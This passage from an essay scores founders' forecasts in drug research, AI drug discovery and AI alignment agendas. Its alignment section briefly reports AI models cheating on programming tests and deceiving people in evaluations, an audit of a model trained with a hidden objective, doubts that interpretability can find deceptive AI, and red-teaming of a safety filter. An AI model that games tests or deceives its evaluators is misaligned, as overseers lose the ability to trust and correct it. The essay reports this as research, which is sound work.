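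The famous forecast about Judah Folkman's work was attributed to James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, rather than to Folkman himself. In 1997 Folkman's laboratory reported that endostatin, a natural protein that inhibits the growth of new blood vessels, repeatedly shrank tumours in mice and that the tumours did not become resistant. On 3 May 1998 a front-page article in the *New York Times* quoted Watson as saying that Folkman would "cure cancer in two years". Watson disputed this in a letter to the paper. He remembered saying that trials should start by the end of the year and would show about a year later whether the drugs worked. Folkman's own comment in the article was that he could take good care of a patient with cancer if the patient was a mouse. The day after the article appeared, shares in EntreMed, the company developing endostatin, closed at more than four times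 their previous price.

Endostatin proved safe in people but rarely shrank their tumours, and EntreMed gave up on it. Meanwhile, Genentech had developed bevacizumab, an antibody that blocks a signal tumours use to attract blood vessels. The FDA approved it in February 2004 for advanced bowel cancer, after a trial in which adding it to chemotherapy raised median survival from 15.6 to 20.3 months. Drugs that block the same signal have since saved the sight of many people with an eye disease in which abnormal vessels damage the retina.

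Folkman was right about the mechanism and right that blocking it could treat cancer. But the benefit took 33 years to arrive and was far smaller than the mouse experiments suggested, and his laboratory's best-known candidate failed. Shaywitz (2024), in *What If You Can't Pick Winners in R&D?*, recalls Folkman's view that researchers can't tell whether they are being persistent or obstinate until they know the outcome.

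### Gene therapy after 1990

French Anderson led the first approved gene therapy trial, which began in September 1990 at the US National Institutes of Health. His team took immune cells from a four-year-old girl with a severe inherited immune deficiency, added a working copy of the faulty gene and returned them to her. She did well, but she was also taking a conventional drug for the disease, so nobody could tell how much the gene therapy had helped.

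By the end of the 1990s, Anderson was predicting that gene therapy would be a treatment for virtually every disease within twenty years. In 1995, an expert panel advising the National Institutes of Health had already found no definite proof that any gene therapy worked and complained that researchers were overselling it. In 1999, an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died from a reaction to the virus that carried the gene. French doctors then used gene therapy to restore the immune systems of several children, but some of them developed leukaemia because the virus had inserted its gene beside one that promotes cancer.

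Safer viruses eventually solved enough of these problems for regulators to approve gene therapies. European regulators approved their first in 2012, and in 2016 they approved one for the disease that Anderson had tried to treat. The FDA followed in 2017 with treatments for some blood cancers and an inherited form of blindness. When Anderson's twenty years ended, around 2019, American doctors had only a handful of gene therapies, mostly for rare conditions. He was right that the approach would work, but it took longer than he predicted and reached far fewer diseases.

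Gene therapy's setbacks had identifiable causes, and researchers could change the carrier that delivered the genes without giving up the idea. That was a better reason to persist than enthusiasm, but it is easier to recognise now than it was in 2002, when an investor could reasonably have called gene therapy a failure.

### The amyloid hypothesis

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid between their brain cells. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins argued in *Science* that the build-up of amyloid causes the disease, and that the other damage and the dementia follow from it. The hypothesis implied that a drug against amyloid should slow or prevent the disease, but it included no timeline for developing one.

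For about twenty-five years, nearly every Alzheimer's drug that targeted amyloid failed. In 2002 the company Elan stopped giving patients a vaccine against amyloid after some developed brain inflammation. Later examinations found that several vaccinated patients had died with severe dementia even though the vaccine had cleared most of the amyloid from their brains. Semagacestat, Eli Lilly's drug to reduce amyloid production, left patients worse off than a placebo did, and Lilly halted its trials in 2010. Clinical Research News' *Ethicists Seek to Improve Risk/Benefit Estimates in Translational Trials* (2011) reported that the ethicists Alex London and Jonathan Kimmelman saw semagacestat as one of a string of failures in medicine.

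Supporters mainly blamed the failures on treating patients too late and removing too little amyloid. Either explanation could have protected the hypothesis indefinitely, much as missing knowledge protected Cyc, but researchers were able to test both. The antibody lecanemab removed large amounts of amyloid from people with early disease. In a trial of about 1,800 patients that reported in 2022, those on the drug declined by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. The FDA approved lecanemab in 2023. That same year, solanezumab, an antibody that does not clear amyloid clumps well, failed even in people who had no symptoms yet, so early treatment was not enough by itself.

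How to score this depends on which claim is being judged. Lecanemab's result is good evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease. But a 27% slowing is far less than many people expected if amyloid were the main cause, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Governments hedged better in 2013, when G8 ministers set a goal of finding "a cure or a disease-modifying therapy" for dementia by 2025. Lecanemab arguably met that goal, but only as a disease-modifying therapy.

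### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. Doctors could in principle inject it so that patients' cells would make a medicine, but it broke down quickly and caused inflammation. The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent the early 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania applying for grants to work on messenger RNA and being turned down. The university demoted her in 1995.

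In 2005 Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that replacing one of the RNA's chemical building blocks with a slightly different one largely prevented the inflammation. Weissman later recalled telling her to expect a great many phone calls, but almost nobody called. He was right that the result was important, but he expected other people to see this sooner than they did. Founders probably often make this kind of mistake without leaving a record of it.

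Vaccines based on the technique prevented about 95% of Covid-19 cases in trials in 2020, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023. The university's judgement in 1995 was a bad outside forecast. The founders had not foreseen everything either. Karikó had mainly hoped to treat disease by supplying missing proteins. That requires repeated doses over years and has proved much harder than making a vaccine, which needs only a few small doses.

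The success of its Covid-19 vaccine encouraged new optimism at Moderna, which invested heavily in other uses of messenger RNA after the pandemic. Shaywitz thinks the company might have slipped into obscurity without Covid-19, and notes that by 2024 disappointing results had led it to announce large cuts to research.

Angiogenesis inhibitors, gene therapy, amyloid drugs and messenger RNA each took about 22 to 33 years to go from an early proposal or trial to an approved product. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed their 101 papers for 19 to 23 years, so they would have recorded most of these approaches as failures. Their 5% rate therefore slightly underestimates eventual success. People tell these four histories because they produced medicines, so they can't be used to estimate the success rate instead.

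### Drugs that companies undervalued

Shaywitz goes further and argues that nobody can pick winners in drug research. When Merck acquired the company that owned pembrolizumab, now one of its best-selling cancer drugs, it did not know how valuable the drug was. Millennium put no value on bortezomib, another successful cancer drug, when it bought the firm developing it. Daniel Drucker, who had done much of the early research on the hormone behind today's obesity drugs, wrote in 2017 that he was worried about whether newer versions would succeed commercially. Those drugs have since become some of the best-selling in history. Like Coulom on computer Go, Drucker was too pessimistic about his own field.

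These examples show that companies miss some very good drugs, but Shaywitz lists only successes, so they don't show that company forecasts are worthless. Judging the forecasts would also require the values that the same companies gave to drugs that failed. If Merck valued most of its failures even lower than pembrolizumab, its forecasts were still useful for ranking drugs. The Sandoz study assessed such estimates much more favourably. Shaywitz says he would love to see the original valuations, but nobody has published them.

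A company's forecast is sometimes insincere. According to Shaywitz, Lilly's head of research, Daniel Skovronsky, has said that Lilly and other firms used to move drugs with weak data into later trials because the drugs met a commercial need. Such drugs generally failed later, at much greater expense.

### Forecasts by companies built on AI

Since about 2012, new companies have promised to find drugs faster or more reliably with artificial intelligence. Their founders have been unusually willing to give numbers and dates for these promises.

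| Company | Forecast | Made in | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | 100 drugs in ten years | 2014 | None approved |
| Exscientia | All new drugs could be AI creations by 2030 | 2020 | Merged into Recursion; first candidate abandoned |
| Isomorphic Labs | First clinical trials by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Missed |
| Isomorphic Labs | First clinical trials by the end of 2026 | 2026 | No trial announced |
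| Insilico | Rentosertib approved three to four years after phase 3 starts | 2026 | Phase 3 started in September |

Recursion, based in Utah, photographs diseased cells and uses software to see which compounds make them look healthy again. Drug Discovery and Development's *Startup Aims to Develop 100 Drugs in 10 Years* (2014) described its plan, which was mainly to find new uses for drugs that other companies had shelved. Chris Gibson, a co-founder, thought the method might suit 25% to 50% of about 4,500 diseases, so a goal of 100 drugs probably seemed modest to him.

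The record of past drugs gives a very different impression. The 18 companies in Schuhmacher and colleagues' analysis won about 16 approvals a year between them, and Recursion was aiming for the equivalent of ten. Shelved drugs that have already passed phase 1 have better odds, about 15% at the ordinary rates, but 100 approvals would still require some 660 drugs to enter phase 2. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because an approval for a new use is easier to get than one for a new drug.)

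Even if "develop" means something less than winning approval, Recursion fell well short, since Fortune (2025) counted only 20-some programmes in trials or earlier stages after more than ten years. One of the two compounds that had inspired the company reached a phase 2 trial with 62 patients. It was safe, but Recursion dropped it in 2025 when longer treatment did not confirm early hints of a benefit. *Recursion Pharmaceuticals Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Rich, 2026) reports five programmes in human trials. The most advanced is REC-4881, for an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel. Phase 3 should start in the second half of 2027, according to *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug* (Griffith, 2026).

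Gibson's later targets were more sensible. He told his staff that if 80% of their drugs failed in trials, they would be twice as good as the industry. He was close to taking an outside view, since he started from the ordinary failure rate and aimed for a plausible improvement.

In January 2020, the British company Exscientia announced that the first drug designed by AI, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering human trials. Its founder, Andrew Hopkins, told the BBC that by the end of the decade all new drugs could "potentially" come from AI. The word "potentially" makes this forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. Exscientia said that designing its drug had taken less than a year instead of the usual four or five. That may well be true, but the company's Japanese partner abandoned the drug after phase 1. In 2023 Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug that was also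 in early testing, and the following year it agreed to merge with Recursion.

Isomorphic Labs has a much shorter record. Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind, founded it in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In January 2025, he said the company would "hopefully" be testing AI-designed drugs in people by the end of the year, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). A year later, Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported that he now expected the first trials by the end of 2026.

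In May 2026 Hassabis said that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials (laboratory and animal tests), which had begun (Quartz, 2026). The 2025 forecast should count as a miss even if he did misspeak, because no forecast could fail if the forecaster were allowed to redefine the event after the deadline. The 2026 forecast looks likely to miss too. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November, Hassabis spoke of moving the first programmes "towards clinical trials". MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials* (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed a first candidate or a date for giving it to people. A lack of money does not explain the delay, as Isomorphic had already raised $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026.

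Among drugs whose target and molecule were both found using AI, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the furthest along in development. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Fortune reported the company's claim that the drug went from concept to human trials in 18 months, against an industry average of four and a half years. In earlier announcements, Insilico said it took 18 months to choose a molecule and about 30 to begin testing it in people.

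In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The trial had four groups, so this compares fewer than 40 people. A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One of the trial's lead investigators expects approval three to four years after that start if all goes well, between September 2029 and September 2030. But the trial's registry entry gives October 2029 for the main results, so the early end of that range already looks unrealistic unless regulators act on partial data.

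Volunteers first took rentosertib in late 2021. If the phase 3 results arrive on schedule, testing in people will have taken about eight years, which is no faster than usual. AI seems to have saved a couple of years at the start of a process that takes around 14, and most of that time is spent watching how patients do.

### Success rates of AI-derived drugs

Consultants at Boston Consulting Group compared the success rates of drugs from AI companies with the usual rates. By the end of 2023, 24 of these molecules had finished phase 1, and 21 (about 88%) had succeeded. Ten had finished phase 2, and four had succeeded.

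| Phase | AI-derived drugs | Plausible range for the true rate | All drugs, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 69% to 96% | 52.0% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17% to 69% | 28.9% |

The phase 1 advantage of AI-derived drugs over drugs in general is probably not due to chance alone. It is less impressive against other benchmarks. An older analysis found that 76.8% of cancer drugs from the 20 largest companies passed phase 1, a rate within the plausible range for AI-derived drugs. The phase 2 result is compatible with AI-derived drugs being much better than others or somewhat worse.

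*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers a reasonable interpretation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI may be good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which is a question about the disease. The review also warns that the sample was small and not random. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, many of these drugs would have passed phase 1 without AI.

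Suppose the phase 1 advantage is real and everything afterwards is ordinary. The chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1 would rise from 7.9% to

$$0.875 \times 0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.13$$

That would be a valuable improvement, but about 87% of the drugs would still fail. The gain would be smaller if safer molecules survive phase 1 only to fail in phase 2. Setbacks since the analysis fit a modest view of AI's contribution so far. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes one of them, a Verge Genomics treatment for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial.

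The first approval of a drug discovered with AI could come soon, but it might do little to settle whether founders' predictions were right. The FDA expects to decide in early 2027 on zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that left 69% to 71% of patients with clear or almost clear skin in its main trials, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning, but it acts on a target that was already known. Nimbus's head of research has said he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

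## Predictions by founders of AI alignment agendas

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to find ways of telling whether they do. Forecasts about it are hard to resolve because there is no agreed test of success. Most alignment researchers ultimately want to control *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, and a method that works on today's models may fail on one that can recognise a test or hide what it is doing. Researchers also disagree about current progress. In 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* disputed the view that current methods had more or less solved the problem.

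The field is also young, and most researchers have described their hopes for their agendas without giving a probability. The probabilities they do give are often for disasters. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, revisits estimates Hubinger made two years earlier. One was a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training AI by trial and error on long tasks that involve influencing the world. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that this figure was too high.

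In many alignment forecasts, researchers predict success "in time", meaning before anyone builds dangerously capable AI. Whether they are right depends on two unknown dates, when the research succeeds and when that AI is built. A researcher whose work runs ten years late can still be right if AI is also delayed, and AI that arrives early can make a forecast wrong even when the work goes exactly to plan.

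### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who works outside the large AI laboratories, made one of the field's clearest bets in his December 2021 essay *The Plan*. His agenda rests on the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are much more useful than others. Wentworth (2025), an update to *The Plan*, illustrates this with gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that any uncertainty about their motion soon grows and makes most details useless for prediction. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, still help, so a human and a superintelligence would both have to describe the gas in those terms.

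In 2023 Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell gave the idea a sharper form, which they call a *natural latent*. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two distant regions of the gas and let Λ be a summary of it. In its simplest form, Λ is a natural latent if, at least approximately,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The equation on the left means that once someone knows the summary, studying one region tells them nothing more about the other. *H* measures remaining uncertainty, so the equation on the right means that either region alone is enough to work out the summary. Temperature roughly meets both conditions, since a thermometer at either end of the box gives the same reading.

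If people's values have an equally natural summary, researchers might find it inside an AI's neural network and direct the AI towards it. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth argues that other approaches also depend on understanding abstraction. Researchers who look inside neural networks usually guess which internal pieces correspond to concepts, and he argues that these guesses fail because the researchers chose pieces that were easy to measure.

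Wentworth gave his plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", and his median guess was that human-level AI was 10 to 15 years away. He thought he would have a workable paradigm (a general roadmap and set of tools) in about five years, whether or not anyone else adopted it. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting natural abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

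Wentworth anticipated the objection that an older organisation had worked on similar theory for years with little progress. He replied that it had asked slightly the wrong questions, since it had studied how to design an AI with provable properties, whereas he wanted a theory that also covered bacteria and markets. This was a specific and possibly good reason to reject the closest reference class, but it also meant setting aside the only track record that could have made his forecast more cautious.

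Wentworth did not develop the algorithms in time. At the end of 2022, he reported that an attempt to compute natural abstractions in a simple simulated world had basically failed, though a more limited version had worked well in a small image-generating network. He also disclosed that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice. He had tried to allow for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises in his public figure of better than 50%, but he still missed his first deadline.

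In the same update, he gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, did grow, but alignment researchers kept working on many other things. If the prediction failed, its Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. One forecast is too few to establish a track record, but few alignment researchers have published any that can be scored.

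Wentworth's optimism fell after another practical failure. *The Plan* (2024) reports that he and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let people change natural latents directly, for example by moving one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little that they called the project a "pretty major mistake". Wentworth had also largely given up hope that the whole field would settle on a paradigm and speed up. He now put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%".

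He and Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. Taken literally, this means work they had to finish in ten years would take them 30 to 40 years at their existing pace. In 2022 he had thought seven years of work remained. But he also said their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people, and that another threefold gain was plausible because working with Lorell had already given him one.

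The 2025 update gives no probability. Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says that he and Lorell must now find the next one, a search he calls "wide open". His five years for a workable paradigm end this month, and by that description he does not have one. One reader replied that his progress did not match his stated beliefs about how close he was. Nate Soares, who led the older organisation, had earlier studied Wentworth's work and found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". Soares was hardly a neutral judge, but his own agenda had also failed by then, and he had said so publicly.

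### MIRI's new directions

That organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

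In 2017 MIRI began new research directions, which Soares (2018) described in general terms in *2018 Update*. The most ambitious was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. Soares thought a powerful AI trained this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted a method that could be applied as broadly but would produce systems people could understand from the start. The method did not have to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or cost.

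Soares described the goal as *deconfusion*, roughly being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared it to how mathematicians eventually learned to reason about infinity. He wrote that it was "very possible" that MIRI, with enough good engineers, could resolve enough confusion before anyone built advanced AI. None of the staff expected the research to fail soon.

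Outsiders could not check this optimism, because MIRI had decided to keep most new results private in case they helped people build dangerous AI. Soares also acknowledged that there were few practical demonstrations of the progress, so even insiders had to judge it mostly by abstract argument.

A year later, MIRI (2019) reported in a fundraising appeal that progress had been slower than expected but steady. Soares said he felt less confused each week and expected exciting results on central problems "reasonably soon". MIRI had added eight researchers in two years and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

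In December 2020, Soares stated that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work (MIRI, 2020). He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected".

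Feeling less confused was evidently a poor guide to whether results were near. The change in Soares's reports, from excitement in 2018 to disappointment mixed with hope in 2019, was a better guide. In the Monsanto experiment, this kind of change gave early warning of failure more than the level of confidence did. A donor who read only the 2019 appeal would have seen an organisation that expected success, but comparing it with the previous year's account would have shown that the results had not come when Soares expected them.

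Fundraising incentives may have affected the tone of MIRI's accounts. MIRI published its hopeful 2019 account while asking donors for $1 million, and admitted failure in 2020, when it held no formal fundraiser. But MIRI did tell donors in the 2019 appeal that Soares was disappointed, and it gave its unsettled plans as one reason for not asking for money in 2020. The failure may therefore explain why there was no fundraiser, rather than the lack of a fundraiser explaining why MIRI admitted the failure.

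In January 2024 MIRI began to prioritise policy and public communication over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI had therefore lowered its forecast for everyone's technical work as well as its own. We don't yet know whether the forecast for the whole field is correct, and the failure of one secret programme is only weak evidence for it.

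### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) set the field's best-known deadline. It announced a new team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would aim to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good as a person at alignment research, and check that it was trustworthy. Many copies of it would then work out how to align something much smarter. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort.

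The announcement included a test, which is rare in this field. A solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. This standard is demanding, but the announcement did not specify how many people must be convinced or who would ask them.

Leike gave intermediate dates in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. He said that after two years the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering. After three years, the team should have mostly finished building the researcher. If AI progress slowed, there might be no model good enough to do the research, and the project would take longer "for the best reasons", since superintelligence would also be further off. If the team simply missed its goal, he said, it would have to tell the public.

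In another interview that summer, Leike put the plan's chance of success at about 80%, one of the few high probabilities stated by the founder of an alignment agenda. Traders on Manifold, a public prediction market, gave it a 22% chance.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised computing power. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the final year. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power. OpenAI did not respond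 to Fortune's request for comment.

The team did publish some research. In December 2023 it reported on what it called weak-to-strong generalisation, using a small model to stand in for human supervisors and a much more capable one to stand in for superintelligence. The question was whether the strong pupil would merely copy its weak teacher's mistakes. The team measured

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{pupil trained by weak teacher}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{pupil trained on correct answers}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

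where each term is a score on the task. A result of 0 means that the pupil did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's errors did no harm. On standard language tasks, a pupil at the level of GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 recovered nearly 80% of the gap with the best method. The pupils recovered far less when they had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. This was a promising start on one part of the plan, but it was a long way from an automated researcher.

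The closure is weak evidence about whether the approach works, because the team lasted ten months of a planned 48 and lacked the resources its leaders had assumed. Leike can defend his forecast as conditional on those resources, but OpenAI can't, because it made the promise and also controlled the computing power. OpenAI wrongly predicted its own behaviour, since its forecast depended partly on what it would spend.

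Leike continued with the approach at Anthropic, where he now leads alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that the automated researcher was "in sight". Claude, Anthropic's AI, was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and had passed the interview they use to test whether applicants can come up with research ideas. But he also said that despite working for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results are difficult to judge, the team had made little progress and did not really know why. He called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

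Some later evidence supports the measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The agents knew what counted as an improvement because public benchmarks already measured these faults, but an automated researcher working on superintelligence might not know what counts as one.

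Leike's three-year timetable for automation ended in July 2026, and by then AI was doing much of the routine work of alignment research. The timetable therefore looks better than his former team's history would suggest. His forecast for solving the whole problem runs until July 2027 and would need remarkable progress within a few months to come true.

Leike has been too pessimistic as well. In early 2025, after seeing models cheat on programming tests and deceive people in evaluations, he wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about his worries. He says the memo "didn't age well" because models released later that year behaved much better. The main measure of their behavior was an automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike calls the audit very imperfect, and he is judging his own pessimism by a test his employer runs on its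 own models.

### Looking inside neural networks

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the desired tool to a brain scan. His actual forecast was slower. On the existing trajectory, he would bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought meeting the 2027 goal would require faster progress than usual, which matters if the date is scored as a prediction.

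Amodei's target of detecting "most model problems" is hard to test because nobody has a complete list of them. A tool that finds eight problems has found most of them if there are ten, but few if there are a hundred. One solution is to plant a problem deliberately. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Searching the data helped some teams, so the exercise does not measure interpretability alone, but a hundred such exercises with varied problems would make Amodei's target checkable.

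Much of the field's optimism rested on *sparse autoencoders*. A neural network represents its input as a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list *x* as a much longer list *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs *x* from *f*. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

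where *x̂* is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second keeps few entries active at once. Researchers hoped that each entry would then stand for a single concept that a person could recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a program.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published disappointing results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests, including kinds that the detector had not seen in training. A much simpler method, a linear classifier applied to the model's original activations, was almost perfect. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did worse, particularly on unfamiliar requests. The team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoder research.

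That was a fair test because it compared the favoured method with a simpler alternative on a task that mattered, but it does not show that sparse autoencoders are useless. Researchers can use them to find possible explanations that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a classifier detects only what it was trained to detect. Nanda's team later released more sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

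In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda concluded more broadly that he expected interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several, but doubted that it could ever be reliable enough alone. Two leading groups that had worked on similar techniques had published nearly opposite expectations within weeks of each other. At least one was badly calibrated about what interpretability could do, though they could both be partly right, since Amodei wrote "most" and Nanda was worried about deception.

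### Three narrower bets

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, took on a more precise problem in December 2021. Its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears to be there. The problem is how to train the AI to say that the diamond is gone, if it knows this, when its trainers see only the camera images. An AI trained to give answers that look right to them might learn to report what the cameras show instead of what it knows.

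ARC tests ideas by having one person propose a training method while another looks for any plausible case in which it would fail. This standard is harsh, but it can rule out an idea within an afternoon. In early 2022 ARC invited the public to take part and received 197 proposals. None solved the problem, but ARC paid out $274,000 in prizes, mostly for ideas that were promising or that needed a new counterexample to defeat them.

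ARC then turned to the mathematics of explaining a neural network's behaviour. In 2025 its researcher Eric Neyman wrote that theoretical progress was the fastest he had seen since he first worked there in 2022. He attributed this mostly to a more specific goal, which was to predict a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. Meeting that goal would be a checkable result, unlike Soares's feeling of being less confused each week. Even then, much work would remain before anyone could ask an AI about the diamond.

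Redwood Research, which later checked Amodei's forecast about code, began in 2021 by trying to train a system to continue stories without ever, as far as anyone could tell, describing someone getting hurt. The researchers used *adversarial training*, in which people looked for inputs that fooled the system's safety filter and the filter then learned from its mistakes. Redwood chose fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe that an AI must never cause.

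Its first report, in May 2022, read as a moderate success. Adversarial training had doubled the time that contractors with a special search tool needed to fool the filter, from 13 minutes to 26. Four months later, the researchers published a much less favourable assessment. They said they had fallen well short of their target, because they could still find failures by random sampling and adversarial training had not reduced their rate. But they did not conclude that the approach could not work, because they might have trained the filter badly.

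The data had hardly changed between the two reports. The first compared the filter with an earlier version, and the second compared it with the original goal. The comparison with the original goal is more useful for judging how an agenda is going, but researchers can easily leave it out.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the most ambitious of these agendas. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed, aims to provide guarantees like those engineers give for bridges. Experts would write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must not happen there. An AI would propose actions with a proof that the risk stayed below a stated limit, and a simple program would check the proof.

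A flawless proof could still show a dangerous action to be safe if the model leaves out something that matters, such as a saboteur. Critics doubt that anyone can model most important situations well enough, while supporters reply that a few valuable uses would be a good start. ARIA has shifted the programme towards its mathematical tools as general-purpose AI has become better at writing proofs. A real application will test whether a guarantee holds, because the operators can count how often the forbidden events occur.

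### An outside check on Anthropic

In the AXRP interview, Leike said that a laboratory's claims about its own AI needed independent assessment because it is "so easy to convince yourself" of what you have an incentive to believe. Such assessments are rare. One of the most detailed is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026 by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models. The review assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

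METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

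If models pose little risk only because their capabilities are limited, that low risk will not last as they improve. It is also little evidence of whether the alignment agenda works, just as a patient's recovery is little evidence of whether a drug works if the patient would have recovered anyway.

METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that an assessment reports "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts at 50% and hears "low risk" should then believe it with a probability of

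$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80}\approx 0.54$$

These numbers are invented, but any assessment that would come out nearly the same either way deserves little weight, however carefully the company did it.

The review covered a claim about the present, which is easier to judge than a four-year forecast. It also depended on Anthropic's willingness to share private material. MIRI's donors had no such review in 2019. An outside reader with access to MIRI's unpublished work might have told them whether the steady progress was real, without revealing anything dangerous.

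### Giving up in public

Several of these researchers voluntarily lowered their forecasts in public. MIRI gave up on its new directions after about three years, and Redwood revised its account within months. Lenat, by contrast, never gave up on Cyc. A report of success is more credible when it comes from a researcher who has reported failures before.

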